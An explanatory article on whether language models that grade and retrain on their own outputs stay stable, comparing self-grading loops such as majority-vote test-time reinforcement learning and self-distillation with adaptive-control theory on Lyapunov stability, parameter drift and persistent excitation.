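# Stability of language models that grade and retrain on their own outputs

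## How a language model trains on outputs it has graded itself

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. In a self-grading loop, the model produces answers, the same model or a copy of it scores them, and the scores determine what the model trains on next. Developers use these loops because human-checked answers are scarce and expensive. But each round changes both the answers and the grades, so a grading error in one round can affect the answers in the next. Decades earlier, engineers studied a similar arrangement in adaptive control, where a controller re-estimates its own parameters while it runs, and worked out in some detail when such systems stay stable.

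### One round on one problem

Suppose a model is asked for the derivative of $f(x) = 3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. The derivative is $6x + 2$, so the right answer is 14. A careless solver might evaluate $f$ itself and get 11. The model attempts the problem 64 times, with some randomness in each attempt, and 32 attempts end in 14, 24 in 11 and 8 in other numbers. The training program is not given the right answer. It counts the final answers, finds that 14 is the most frequent, and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that ends in 14 and 0 to the rest. It then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded attempts somewhat more probable, draws 64 new attempts, and repeats the process.

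*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this procedure as test-time reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school competition, it raised one model's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% without any labelled answers. But if the counts had gone the other way, with 32 attempts ending in 11 and 24 in 14, the same steps would have made the wrong answer, 11, more probable.

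The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In the example, it assigns a probability of about 0.5 to 14, 0.375 to 11 and 0.125 to all other answers combined. A *sample* is one answer drawn from that distribution. A *grader* gives each sample a numerical score, called the *reward*. The grader can be a vote, a confidence measure, a written judgement or an outside check. The winning answer in the vote, 14, is a *pseudo-label*, meaning that it is treated as correct because the model's own outputs favour it, although nobody has checked it.

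*Reinforcement learning* changes the weights to raise the expected reward. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each sample against the others for the same problem. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the sample's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Distilled Reasoner*). In the example both are 0.5, so each attempt that ends in 14 gets a score of +1 and every other attempt gets −1. If all 64 attempts agreed, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem, whether the shared answer was 14 or 11.

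Many versions also penalise movement away from a reference policy, typically an earlier state of the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, write the standard objective, for each prompt, as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

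$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

The divergence would be about 0.02 if a round of training moved the example policy from (0.5, 0.375, 0.125) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and about 0.69 if training put all the probability on 14. A reference that pulls the model back in this way is called an *anchor*.

*Preference optimisation* trains a model on pairs of answers. The training program pairs an attempt that ends in 14 with one that ends in 11 and marks the first as the winner. Training then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measuring both against the reference policy. The usual form is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

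*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the token-by-token probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both come from the same model. The derivative problem comes from Zhao and colleagues, who use it to illustrate this method. The student's prompt holds only the question, while the teacher's prompt also holds a reference solution that ends in 14. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher, without writing anything, assigns probabilities for each next token of that attempt. Training shrinks the divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. A student that starts to evaluate $f$ instead of its derivative can therefore be corrected at the token where it goes wrong, whereas a vote yields one grade for the whole attempt.

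### Who generates, who grades, what changes, what comes in from outside

Four features distinguish published loops well enough: what generates the outputs, what grades them, what the process updates, and what external evidence enters. External evidence is information from outside the loop, such as human-written text, proof-checker results or labelled answers.

The table applies the questions to five processes, including self-rewarding and Self-Refine. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model scores its own responses in writing, and the best and worst become a preference pair. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses separate prompts to have a model draft an answer, criticise the draft and revise it, without any training.

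| Process | Who generates | Who grades | What changes | External evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | The model | The same model, in writing | Weights | Human-written examples at the start |
| Majority-vote training | The model | A vote among its samples | Weights | The questions only |
| Self-distillation | The model, as student | The same model or an older copy, as teacher | Weights | Often a reference solution in the teacher's prompt |
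| Plain retraining on synthetic text | An earlier generation of the model | Nobody | Weights | None, unless developers add human text |
| Refining an answer in context | The model | The same model, in a written critique | The draft only | None by default |

Plain retraining has no grader, and in-context refinement does not change the model's weights, so neither is strictly a self-grading loop. Both are useful for comparison because each lacks one part of the loop.

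The column for external evidence probably matters most. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an automated, repeated process and explicitly allows outside verifiers, so a method can be called self-improvement and still rely heavily on outside checks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) ranks graders from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests that run code, trained or prompted judges, and the model's own confidence and self-agreement. Loops with graders nearer the top have shown stronger improvement, though Chen and colleagues describe this as a qualitative pattern in the literature, not a measured law.

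*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) directly compares plain voting with voting that includes a code check. A verifier model turned each attempt into a short Python program, ran it, and gave extra votes to attempts whose final answer matched the program's output. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 7.7% to 15.8% with plain voting and to 20.8% with the code check. The test set has only thirty problems, so the five-point difference is about one and a half problems, but plain voting also scored lower on the study's other benchmarks and models.

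External evidence can take a less obvious form than a correct answer. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher worked solutions from an expert model, usually a larger one, and found that the solutions' correctness mostly did not matter. Correct and incorrect solutions pushed the student in nearly the same direction, except at the tokens of the final answer. The external evidence in this case seems to have been the expert's way of reasoning.

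### Fixed points and feedback

A *closed loop* is a process whose output affects its own later input. (Chen and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems that apply their own improvements without human review.) Much of what control theory has to offer on closed loops starts from a one-line recursion. Let $e_t$ be the size of some error in round $t$, and let each round multiply it by a constant:

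$$e_{t+1} = a\, e_t.$$

With $a = 0.8$, an error of 5 becomes 4, then 3.2, and after ten rounds it is about 0.5. With $a = 1.2$, it becomes 6, then 7.2, and after ten rounds it is about 31. In both cases zero error is a *fixed point*, a state that does not change in the next round. The fixed point is *stable* if small departures from it die out, as they do at 0.8, and *unstable* if they grow, as they do at 1.2. Feedback is *negative* if it counteracts a departure and *positive* if it adds to it.

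Negative feedback can be unstable if it corrects too much. A loop that corrects an error of 5 by subtracting 12.5 leaves an error of −7.5, which is further from zero, and the next correction overshoots by more. A stable loop can also settle at a large error. If a *disturbance*, an error from a source that the learning rule does not model, adds 1 in every round, the loop with $a = 0.8$ settles at an error of 5, because $0.8 \times 5 + 1 = 5$, while the loop with $a = 1.2$ never settles.

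The voting loop reduces to the same arithmetic if each update exactly maximises the objective above. By a standard result, the maximising policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$. One round therefore multiplies the odds of the pseudo-label against any rival answer by $e^{1/\tau}$, or about 1.25 when $\tau = 4.5$. Suppose also that the latest policy becomes the new reference after every round, as Wang and colleagues propose. With the same algorithm and update strength, the initial majority then determines which answer gains. If 14 leads the vote, the odds of 11 against 14 start at 24 to 32, or 0.75, and shrink by a factor of 0.8 per round. If 11 leads instead, those odds start at 1.33 and grow by a factor of 1.25 per round.

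An even split between the two answers behaves like an unstable fixed point, where chance in one draw decides which answer wins and later rounds widen the lead. Wang and colleagues show that, for problems with two possible answers, drawing more samples makes the vote steadier but cannot correct the majority when the policy itself favors the wrong answer. If the reference stays permanently anchored to the original policy, the odds of 11 against 14 move once, to 0.6 or to 1.67, and then stop. The anchor limits the damage from a wrong vote and the benefit of a right one equally.

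The theorem describes an idealised update on a single problem, and actual training only partly matches it. Liao and colleagues describe the same spiral in language models, in which a popular wrong answer earns reward, gains vote share and so earns reward more reliably. They also found that wrong majorities are much more common on harder benchmarks. If each problem evolved separately, training could at best raise a model's accuracy to that of its initial majority vote, but Zuo and colleagues found that trained models exceeded that level. A plausible inference is that this happens because the model uses the same weights for all problems, so training on problems where the vote is right can correct its answers to problems where the vote is wrong.

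A grader can also give almost no useful feedback. When Madaan and colleagues applied in-context refinement to school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. The critiques limited the gains, since ChatGPT's feedback in 94% of instances was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains exceeded 5%. In the recursion, the unaided critique gave a multiplier close to 1. These models are from 2023, and current ones may well catch more of their own mistakes.

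### From checked answers to self-graded ones

The early methods kept an outside check in every round. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that reached the right answer, trained the original model further on it (fine-tuning), and repeated the process. Questions the model got wrong gave no training signal, so they supplied the answer as a hint and had the model reason towards it. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model thirty times larger. Zelikman and colleagues also pointed out that keeping only the correct attempts approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0.

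In 2023 Caglar Gulcehre and colleagues introduced Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) and applied it to machine translation. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified the method for mathematics and programming. In each round, the model generates many solutions, and the method discards those that fail a correctness check and fine-tunes on the rest. Improvement tailed off after a couple of rounds, possibly because the model was overfitting to a small set of training problems. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original model, as in STaR, so errors could pass between rounds only through the data and not through accumulated changes to the weights.

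In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues replaced the outside check with a majority vote for a single round. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues used the model's own written scores as the training signal. Chen and colleagues call the 2024 work the first widely noted case of a genuinely recursive training loop.

Such loops are now common, at least in research. The survey by Chen and colleagues, dated July 2026, covers 1,250 papers from 2024 onwards, of which 340 concern loops that update a model's weights in a training phase. About three quarters of the 1,250 papers appeared in 2026, but the sampling favours recent work, so the growth is probably less steep than that figure suggests. Paper counts are also weak evidence of what the leading laboratories do internally, but Chen and colleagues describe self-refinement against a fixed outside evaluator as "already industrial practice". Self-distillation on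 the model's own attempts barely existed as a line of work before 2026 and now accounts for 56 of the papers.

In most of these systems a human still audits the results, and many have some outside check on the answers. How much auditing or outside checking a loop needs depends on when its grading reduces the errors that get through (negative feedback) and when it amplifies them (positive feedback).

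## Adaptive controllers and what they share with self-training models

For some simple systems, control engineers can prove that a loop that uses its own errors to retune itself will shrink those errors. Much of this theory grew out of work on autopilots in the 1950s. Engineers wanted autopilots that adjusted themselves in flight because no fixed setting suited all the conditions high-performance aircraft fly in, as Annaswamy and Fradkov recount in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021). In 1957 Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to perform better, a definition that would fit a self-grading loop fairly well.

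The *plant* is the process being controlled, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor, and the engineer only partly knows how it behaves. The *reference signal* is the behaviour the plant should follow, such as the altitude a pilot has selected. The *controller* measures how far the plant deviates from the reference signal and applies a correction. An ordinary controller's settings stay fixed, but an adaptive controller also has an *estimator*, a rule that uses the measured errors to retune the controller while it runs. The *adaptation gain* sets how much an error of a given size changes the controller's settings.

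### The smallest case

Let $x$ be the plant's deviation from its target and $x'$ the rate at which the deviation changes. Suppose that

$$x' = a x + u,$$

where $u$ is the correction and $a$ is a constant that the engineer does not know. If $a$ is positive, the deviation grows exponentially without a correction. The controller applies $u = -kx$, where $k$ is its *gain*. The two together give $x' = (a-k)x$, so the deviation shrinks whenever $k$ is larger than $a$. Someone who knew $a$ could set $k = a + 1$ and stop there. Without that knowledge, the controller can use the learning rule

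$$k' = g x^2,$$

where $g > 0$ is the adaptation gain. The rule raises $k$ for as long as any deviation remains. The University of Illinois' *Adaptive Control* lecture notes work through the case $g = 1$.

The proof that this works uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity somewhat like energy, which is never negative and never rises while the system runs. A suitable choice is

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2g},$$

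where $k^*$ is any number larger than $a$. Its rate of change is

$$V' = x x' + \frac{(k-k^*)\,k'}{g} = (a-k)x^2 + (k-k^*)x^2 = -(k^*-a)\,x^2.$$

The terms in $k$ cancel, and because $k^*$ is larger than $a$, $V$ falls whenever $x$ is not zero. The learning rule contains neither $a$ nor $k^*$, which are needed only for the proof.

Since $V$ cannot rise, $x$ and $k$ both stay bounded. Integrating over time gives

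$$(k^*-a)\int_0^\infty x^2\,dt \le V(0),$$

so the total squared deviation is finite. The deviation also cannot change arbitrarily fast, because $a$, $k$ and $x$ are all bounded. If it kept returning to some fixed size, the total would therefore be infinite. So $x$ goes to zero, a step that engineers know as Barbalat's lemma. The gain $k$ never falls and cannot rise without limit, so it settles at a constant.

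That constant has little to do with the plant's true parameter. Setting $k^* = a$ makes $V$ exactly constant, and for any nonzero starting deviation $x_0$ and starting gain $k_0$ the final gain is

$$k_\infty = a + \sqrt{(k_0-a)^2 + g x_0^2}.$$

With $a = 1$, $k_0 = 0$ and $g = 1$, the gain ends at about 2.41 if the deviation starts at 1 and at about 4.16 if it starts at 3. Both gains control the same plant, but neither is an estimate of $a$, so a controller can behave well without learning correctly. A companion set of notes from the University of Illinois describes the method as a search through possible gains until one works.

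The theorem also allows poor behaviour before the system settles. If $g$ is 0.01 instead of 1, a deviation that starts at 1 grows to about 10 before $k$ is large enough to reduce it.

Larger adaptive systems behave the same way. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, demonstrate a standard design in which the plant has to imitate a reference model of the desired response. Partway through a simulated run, they cut the plant's damping coefficient (its friction) from 10 to 0.1. The estimator quickly changed the gains, and the output kept following the reference. They want such a controller to keep signals bounded and make the tracking error vanish, and they note that the parameters do not necessarily converge. *Accelerating Adaptive Systems via Normalized Parameter Estimation Laws* (2025) also treats parameter convergence as desirable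 but secondary. However, parameters that have not converged can drift indefinitely if some estimation error persists (*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, 2026).

### Matching the parts

The table pairs the parts of an adaptive controller with those of a self-grading loop. The last column is a judgement of how well each pair fits.

| Adaptive control | Self-grading loop | Fit |
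|---|---|---|
| Plant | The prompts, as problems to answer correctly | Loose: a prompt does not usually react to earlier answers |
| Controller | Policy | Good: both turn an input into an action |
| Estimator | Grader, together with the weight update | Partial: training changes the grader as well |
| Reference signal | External evidence | Good where such evidence exists, but some loops have none after the start |
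| Disturbance | Grading error | Partial: grading errors depend on the policy |
| Adaptation gain | Learning rate | Good |

Other pairings are possible. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a control loop in which the language model is the plant (the system being controlled), human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) also treats the model as the plant, with an error detector as its sensor. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which part is the plant, which is a reason to treat the correspondence as an analogy. A theorem from control theory applies to a training process only if its assumptions hold for that process, whatever the parts are called.

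### Where the match breaks down

The most serious mismatch is in measurement. The proof above relies on the controller measuring $x$ with an instrument that learning does not alter. In a self-grading loop, the model being trained also does the grading, so each update can change how the loop measures errors.

A small change to the example shows why this matters. Suppose the sensor reads $mx$ instead of $x$, and the learning rule uses the reading. A constant $m$ does no harm, since it only turns the adaptation gain into $gm^2$. But let $a = 1$, $g = 1$, $x_0 = 1$ and $k_0 = 0$, and let the sensor lose sensitivity over time as $m = e^{-2t}$. The deviation can grow no faster than $e^{t}$, so the reading is never more than $e^{-t}$, and $k$ can gain at most

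$$\int_0^\infty e^{-2t}\,dt = 0.5.$$

It has to exceed 1 but never reaches 1. The true deviation then grows forever, at least as fast as $e^{t/2}$, while the reading falls to zero.

This is a theorem about a one-variable system with a failing sensor. Applying it to language models is an inference, but voting loops have a clear counterpart to the failing sensor, since the reward signal vanishes once all the samples agree, even on a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which majority-vote training at first improved both the model's answers and the quality of its own supervision, but accuracy suddenly collapsed after prolonged training. The mismatch therefore removes the guarantee and also makes instability more likely, at least if the grader gets worse.

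Graders can also get better. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) assumes that a model gets better at both solving problems and verifying answers during training, and that the gap between these two abilities drives improvement. Under these assumptions, the gap approaches its limit exponentially, and the paper fits the resulting curves to measurements on two sets of mathematics problems. But because the paper assumes that verification ability rises, it cannot show when a grader will start to deteriorate.

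Keeping the instrument outside the loop would restore part of the guarantee. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) study systems that rewrite their own answers, prompts or contexts, with a separate rule for choosing which rewrites to deploy. They prove guarantees that hold for any method of proposing rewrites, provided the rule is applied to data the proposer has not seen. To keep average performance from falling, for instance, the rule must accept only improvements larger than the noise in the estimate. In simulations that enforced the theorems' conditions, no failures occurred and the loops still improved, though they accepted fewer updates and needed more evaluation data. With the smaller samples common in practice, leaving out any one component of the rule produced the failure the theory predicted.

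The example also assumed that a positive $u$ raises $x$. If the plant is instead $x' = ax + bu$ with $b = -1$, every correction pushes $x$ the wrong way. The larger deviation raises $k$, which makes the correction stronger still. For positive $a$, both the deviation and $k$ become infinite in finite time. According to the University of Illinois notes, Morse conjectured in 1983 that no controller could stabilise such a plant unless the sign of $b$ was known. Nussbaum disproved the conjecture the same year with a controller that tries both directions.

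In a self-grading loop, this sign corresponds to whether the model becomes more accurate when it gives more probability to highly graded answers. In a loop that grades by majority vote, the sign is right only on problems where the majority is right, so a single batch of training problems probably contains both signs. Instability is more likely on problems where the majority is wrong. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the runaway ends with the model always giving the same wrong answer. Nussbaum's remedy does not help here because it needs a true measurement of the deviation to find out which direction works.

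Adaptive control theorems also place strong conditions on the plant. In the standard results that Annaswamy and Fradkov review, the unknown parameters enter linearly. Some fixed setting of the controller must also reproduce the reference behaviour exactly. Vernade and colleagues compare this to assuming in reinforcement learning that the learner can represent the best policy. A language model has billions of parameters that enter nonlinearly, so the theorems do not apply to it. This weakens the conclusion but does not itself make instability more likely. A large model may well be able to represent a good policy more easily than a small controller can. Its weights can also move in many more directions without changing its behaviour on the training data.

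Training in batches adds a danger that the smallest case does not have. In continuous time the controller corrects its course at every instant, so any positive $g$ works. Now let an error grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and let the controller subtract $k$ times the error:

$$x_{t+1} = (1.2 - k_t)\,x_t, \qquad k_{t+1} = k_t + g x_t^2.$$

For a fixed $k$, the error shrinks only if $k$ is between 0.2 and 2.2. Above 2.2, the controller overshoots so far that the error grows. Both of the following examples start with $x = 5$ and $k = 0$. With $g = 0.01$, the error goes from 5 to 6, 5.7, 3.4 and 0.9, and then shrinks toward zero. With $g = 0.2$, it goes from 5 to 6, −22.8 and 251, and keeps growing, because $k$ has passed 2.2 and can only rise.

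Vernade and colleagues explain that rigorous proofs in discrete time typically need small adaptation gains or changes to the learning rule. One such change, normalisation, limits the size of each update. Replacing $x_t^2$ by $x_t^2/(1+x_t^2)$ in the example keeps each increase in $k$ below $g$, and the loop with $g = 0.2$ then settles. Another change, projection, keeps the parameters within a set range. Small learning rates and a KL penalty probably have a similar effect in language-model training. Delay is a related hazard. The MIT rule, an early adaptation method, could become unstable when the adjustment lagged behind the measured error.

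Random sampling is easier to deal with, up to a point. A classical result that Annaswamy and Fradkov describe lets noise average out if the step sizes $\gamma_n$ satisfy

$$\sum_n \gamma_n = \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_n \gamma_n^2 < \infty,$$

as they do for $\gamma_n = 1/n$. The steps must be large enough in total to reach the solution from any starting point, but must shrink fast enough for the noise to die away. The result also requires a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley, and the loss of a language model is not convex. Noise that does not average out mostly weakens the conclusion, from an error that vanishes to one that stays small. A majority that is consistently wrong is a bias, though, and smaller steps only slow its effect.

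A language model is easier to recover than an unstable plant because its policy does not change between updates. Developers can pause the training, test the model, and go back to saved weights if it has deteriorated. An unstable plant, such as some aircraft, gets worse by itself if the controller stops, and engineers cannot return it to a saved state. But going back to saved weights helps only if somebody notices the deterioration, and that again requires a measurement that the training loop has not corrupted.

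### Control theory applied to language models

Several groups linked the two fields directly in 2025 and 2026, though mostly for models whose weights stay fixed. The survey by Nosrati and colleagues finds three kinds of link: language models that help engineers design controllers, control methods that steer what language models produce, and mathematical treatments of the models as dynamical systems. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) surveys models that help control physical equipment and finds that stability remains largely unanalysed when a model's output switches the system between modes of operation. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) comes closer to self-modification, giving stability conditions for agents that may change their own controller settings, workflows or goals while they operate.

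Much of the experimental work borrows from the PID controller, which bases its correction on the current error (proportional), the accumulated past error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025) apply it to activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity as it generates text. They show that popular steering methods amount to proportional control, and they add the integral and derivative terms.

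Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, uses the same idea to decide when a model should rewrite its own instructions. The proportional gate permits an edit after any sufficiently large error, the integral gate waits until errors have accumulated, and the derivative gate undoes an edit if errors rise afterwards. In one task, a 14-billion-parameter model had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 100 that changed occasionally, and 10% of the feedback was false. The integral gate had an average error of 4.4 with 39 calls to the editor, while TextGrad, an existing prompt optimiser, had an average error of 5.2 with 105 calls. Results varied enough across the five runs that the difference in error may be chance, but the reduction in calls is clear. The feedback came from the task itself, with random corruption, so the model had no influence on how its errors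 were measured. Xu places self-rewarding models in a separate category because their feedback changes the weights.

CyberCorrect also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it is closer to self-grading because it detects errors through the model's agreement with itself, its stated confidence and checks of its reasoning. On 440 reasoning tasks, its final accuracy was 79.8%, against 73.6% for the best competing method. Wu and colleagues also report that overshoot, where a correction makes an answer worse, fell from 13.9% to 8.2%. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures because Wu and colleagues define overshoot as a rise in the error detector's own severity score, which the system also uses to decide when to undo a correction.

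*EntroPIC* applies control during weight training. *EntroPIC* (2025) holds a policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, near a target. After each step the method computes the entropy error $e_k$ and sets a training coefficient to

$$\alpha = K_p e_k + K_i \sum_{t<k} e_t,$$

where $K_p$ and $K_i$ are fixed gains. Near the target, this reduces to a two-variable version of the recursion $e_{t+1} = a e_t$, which standard methods can check for stability. But stable entropy does not imply correct answers. A policy that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.375 has exactly the same entropy as a policy with those two probabilities swapped.

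None of this work proves a stability theorem for self-grading training. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) presents a method that learns what information to put in a model's prompt. It offers no proof as strong as a Lyapunov argument because the system being controlled is a language model whose outputs are random, even though its weights are frozen. A self-grading loop has the same randomness, and its model's weights also change. The lack of a theorem may be partly cultural. Vernade and colleagues observe that control researchers usually expect a mathematical guarantee, while reinforcement learning researchers judge a method mainly by its benchmark results.

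The nearest result comes from statistical learning theory. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves finite-sample guarantees for a model that repeatedly rewards its own high-confidence outputs. In its analysis, the model first stabilises and then learns efficiently, and the influence of a poor starting model fades over the rounds. Since the reward is the model's own confidence, the theorem seems to bear more on whether the loop settles than on whether its final answers are correct.

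## Parameter drift and the need for informative data

The stability proof for the scalar controller assumes that nothing but the controller acts on the plant, and so does the standard theorem for larger adaptive systems, as stated in *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021). But wind, friction and sensor noise also affect real plants, and grading errors affect a self-grading loop. A small, persistent disturbance is enough to invalidate the guarantee, and the controller's performance can appear to keep improving while this happens.

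### Drift under a constant disturbance

Add a constant disturbance $v$ to the plant and leave the controller as it was:

$$x' = ax + u + v, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad k' = g x^2.$$

The deviation now follows $x' = -(k-a)x + v$. Once $k$ is well above $a$, the deviation quickly approaches the value at which the two terms balance:

$$x \approx \frac{v}{k-a}.$$

This value is never zero, so $k$ never stops rising. Substituting it into the learning rule gives

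$$(k-a)' \approx \frac{g v^2}{(k-a)^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k-a \approx (3 g v^2 t)^{1/3}.$$

With $g = v = 1$, $k-a$ is about 30 and $x$ is about 0.03 at $t = 9{,}000$. At $t = 9$ million, $k-a$ is about 300 and $x$ is about 0.003. A disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to produce the same gain, but the gain still grows without limit.

The Lyapunov function shows where the proof fails. With the disturbance included, its rate of change is

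$$V' = -(k^*-a)x^2 + xv,$$

which is positive whenever $x$ lies between zero and $v/(k^*-a)$. $V$ can therefore rise when the deviation is small, and a successful controller keeps the deviation small nearly all the time.

Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, prove that a closely related controller stays bounded if the disturbance has finite total energy ($\int v^2\,dt < \infty$). In their simulation with a disturbance that keeps oscillating, the gain kept rising. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) reports the same outcome in a simulation based on wing rock, a rolling oscillation of aircraft, where the controller regulated the motion very well while its parameters grew without bound. Annaswamy and Fradkov attribute this kind of drift to wind-up, in which the learning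 rule adds up past errors, including the part caused by the disturbance, which no parameter setting can remove.

The score can therefore improve while the parameter drifts without bound. An operator who watches only $x$ sees the error fall tenfold between $t = 9{,}000$ and $t = 9$ million, and has no reason to intervene. The high gain causes problems later, because it amplifies sensor noise and reduces the delay the controller can tolerate. In the batch version of the controller, the error grows once $k$ passes 2.2, so drift ends in sudden failure. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) lists parameter drift among five ways in which an adaptive controller can become unstable, separately from adapting too fast.

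### Persistent excitation

The learning rule in this example gets information about $k$ only through $x$. As the controller succeeds, $x$ shrinks, which removes the data that could have corrected the drift.

Engineers call the signals that multiply the unknown parameters the *regressor*, written $\phi$. The regressor is *persistently exciting* if there are a window length $T$ and a constant $\alpha > 0$ such that

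$$\int_t^{t+T} \phi(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)^{\top} d\tau \;\ge\; \alpha I \qquad \text{for every } t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. An equivalent condition is that $\int_t^{t+T} (\phi^{\top} w)^2\, d\tau$ is at least $\alpha$ for every direction $w$ of length 1 in the space of parameters. If someone changed the parameters in any direction at all, the predictions would change noticeably within every window.

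Suppose an engineer wants to learn both $a$ and $b$ in the plant $x' = ax + bu$, and the controller is holding $x$ steady at 1 by applying a correction $u = -2$. Since $x' = 0$, the data imply only that $a = 2b$. The pairs (2, 1), (4, 2) and (200, 100) fit equally well, however long the engineer waits. The regressor is $(1, -2)$, so moving the estimates in the direction $(2, 1)$ changes the prediction by $1 \times 2 - 2 \times 1 = 0$. If noise moves the estimates along this line, the data can't correct them. Briefly switching off the correction lets the engineer find both parameters, because $x' = a$ when $x = 1$ and $u = 0$, and $b$ then follows from $a = 2b$.

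Signals can also vary constantly without being informative enough. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the regressor $(\sin t, -\sin t)$. The second component is always the negative of the first, so the data determine the difference between the two parameters but not their individual values. Cao and colleagues developed an estimator that identifies which directions the data constrain. Without noise, its error in those directions shrinks to zero exponentially. Several such estimators can recover all the parameters by exchanging estimates, provided that for each direction, at least one estimator has data that carry information about it.

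In 1986 Narendra and Annaswamy proved how much excitation is enough to withstand a disturbance. In their setting, which Annaswamy and Fradkov review, the plant has to imitate a reference model with state $x_m$. The excitation level $\epsilon_0$ measures how strongly $x_m$ moves in its least excited direction. All signals and parameters stay bounded if

$$\epsilon_0 > k_0\, v_{\max},$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the largest size of the disturbance and $k_0$ is a constant that depends on the reference model.

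The scalar plant can be checked by hand with the reference model $x_m' = -x_m + r$ and a constant command $r$, so that $x$ should settle at $r$. The controller becomes $u = -kx + r$ and the learning rule becomes $k' = g(x - x_m)x$. For this model $k_0 = 1$, and the condition is that $r$ is larger than the disturbance. A constant command is informative enough here only because there is a single unknown. With $a = g = 1$, $v = -1$ and $r = 2$, $k$ settles at 1.5 and $x$ settles at exactly 2. If $r$ is 0.5 instead, $k$ rises forever, roughly as $\sqrt{t/2}$, and $x$ ends up near 0 rather than 0.5.

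Narendra and Annaswamy also proved a partial converse, which is that for some systems and disturbances, some reference signals make the parameters diverge. But weak excitation does not always cause divergence. If the disturbance in the example is $+1$ instead of $-1$, $k$ settles at 4 even though the command of 0.5 is still below the threshold.

The drawback of excitation is that the operator has to keep disturbing a system that seems to be working. In 1960 Feldbaum described the best controller for an uncertain plant as having two parts, one that probes the plant to learn about it and one that acts cautiously to keep it stable. Too much of either harms the other. Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that good tracking does not require persistent excitation, so operators have little day-to-day reason to maintain it.

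All of this is an inference when applied to language models. A model with billions of weights probably never satisfies the full condition, so it is more useful to ask which of its behaviours the training data constrain. In a voting loop, a problem on which all samples agree yields no training signal, but training on other problems still changes the weights that produce its answer. The most obvious source of excitation is external evidence. Because the condition applies to every window, providing a batch of human-written examples only at the start does not satisfy it, and the timing of later evidence may matter as well as its amount.

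### Leakage, dead zones and projection

When engineers cannot guarantee informative data, they change the learning rule. The three standard changes all keep the parameters bounded, but each has a drawback.

*Leakage*, also called sigma-modification, continually pulls the parameter back towards zero:

$$k' = g(x^2 - s k),$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the pull. Let $a = g = 1$ and $s = 0.01$. With $v = 1$, the gain stops rising when $x^2 = sk$. Since $x = 1/(k-1)$, this means $k(k-1)^2 = 100$, so $k$ settles near 5.3 and $x$ near 0.23. The drift is gone.

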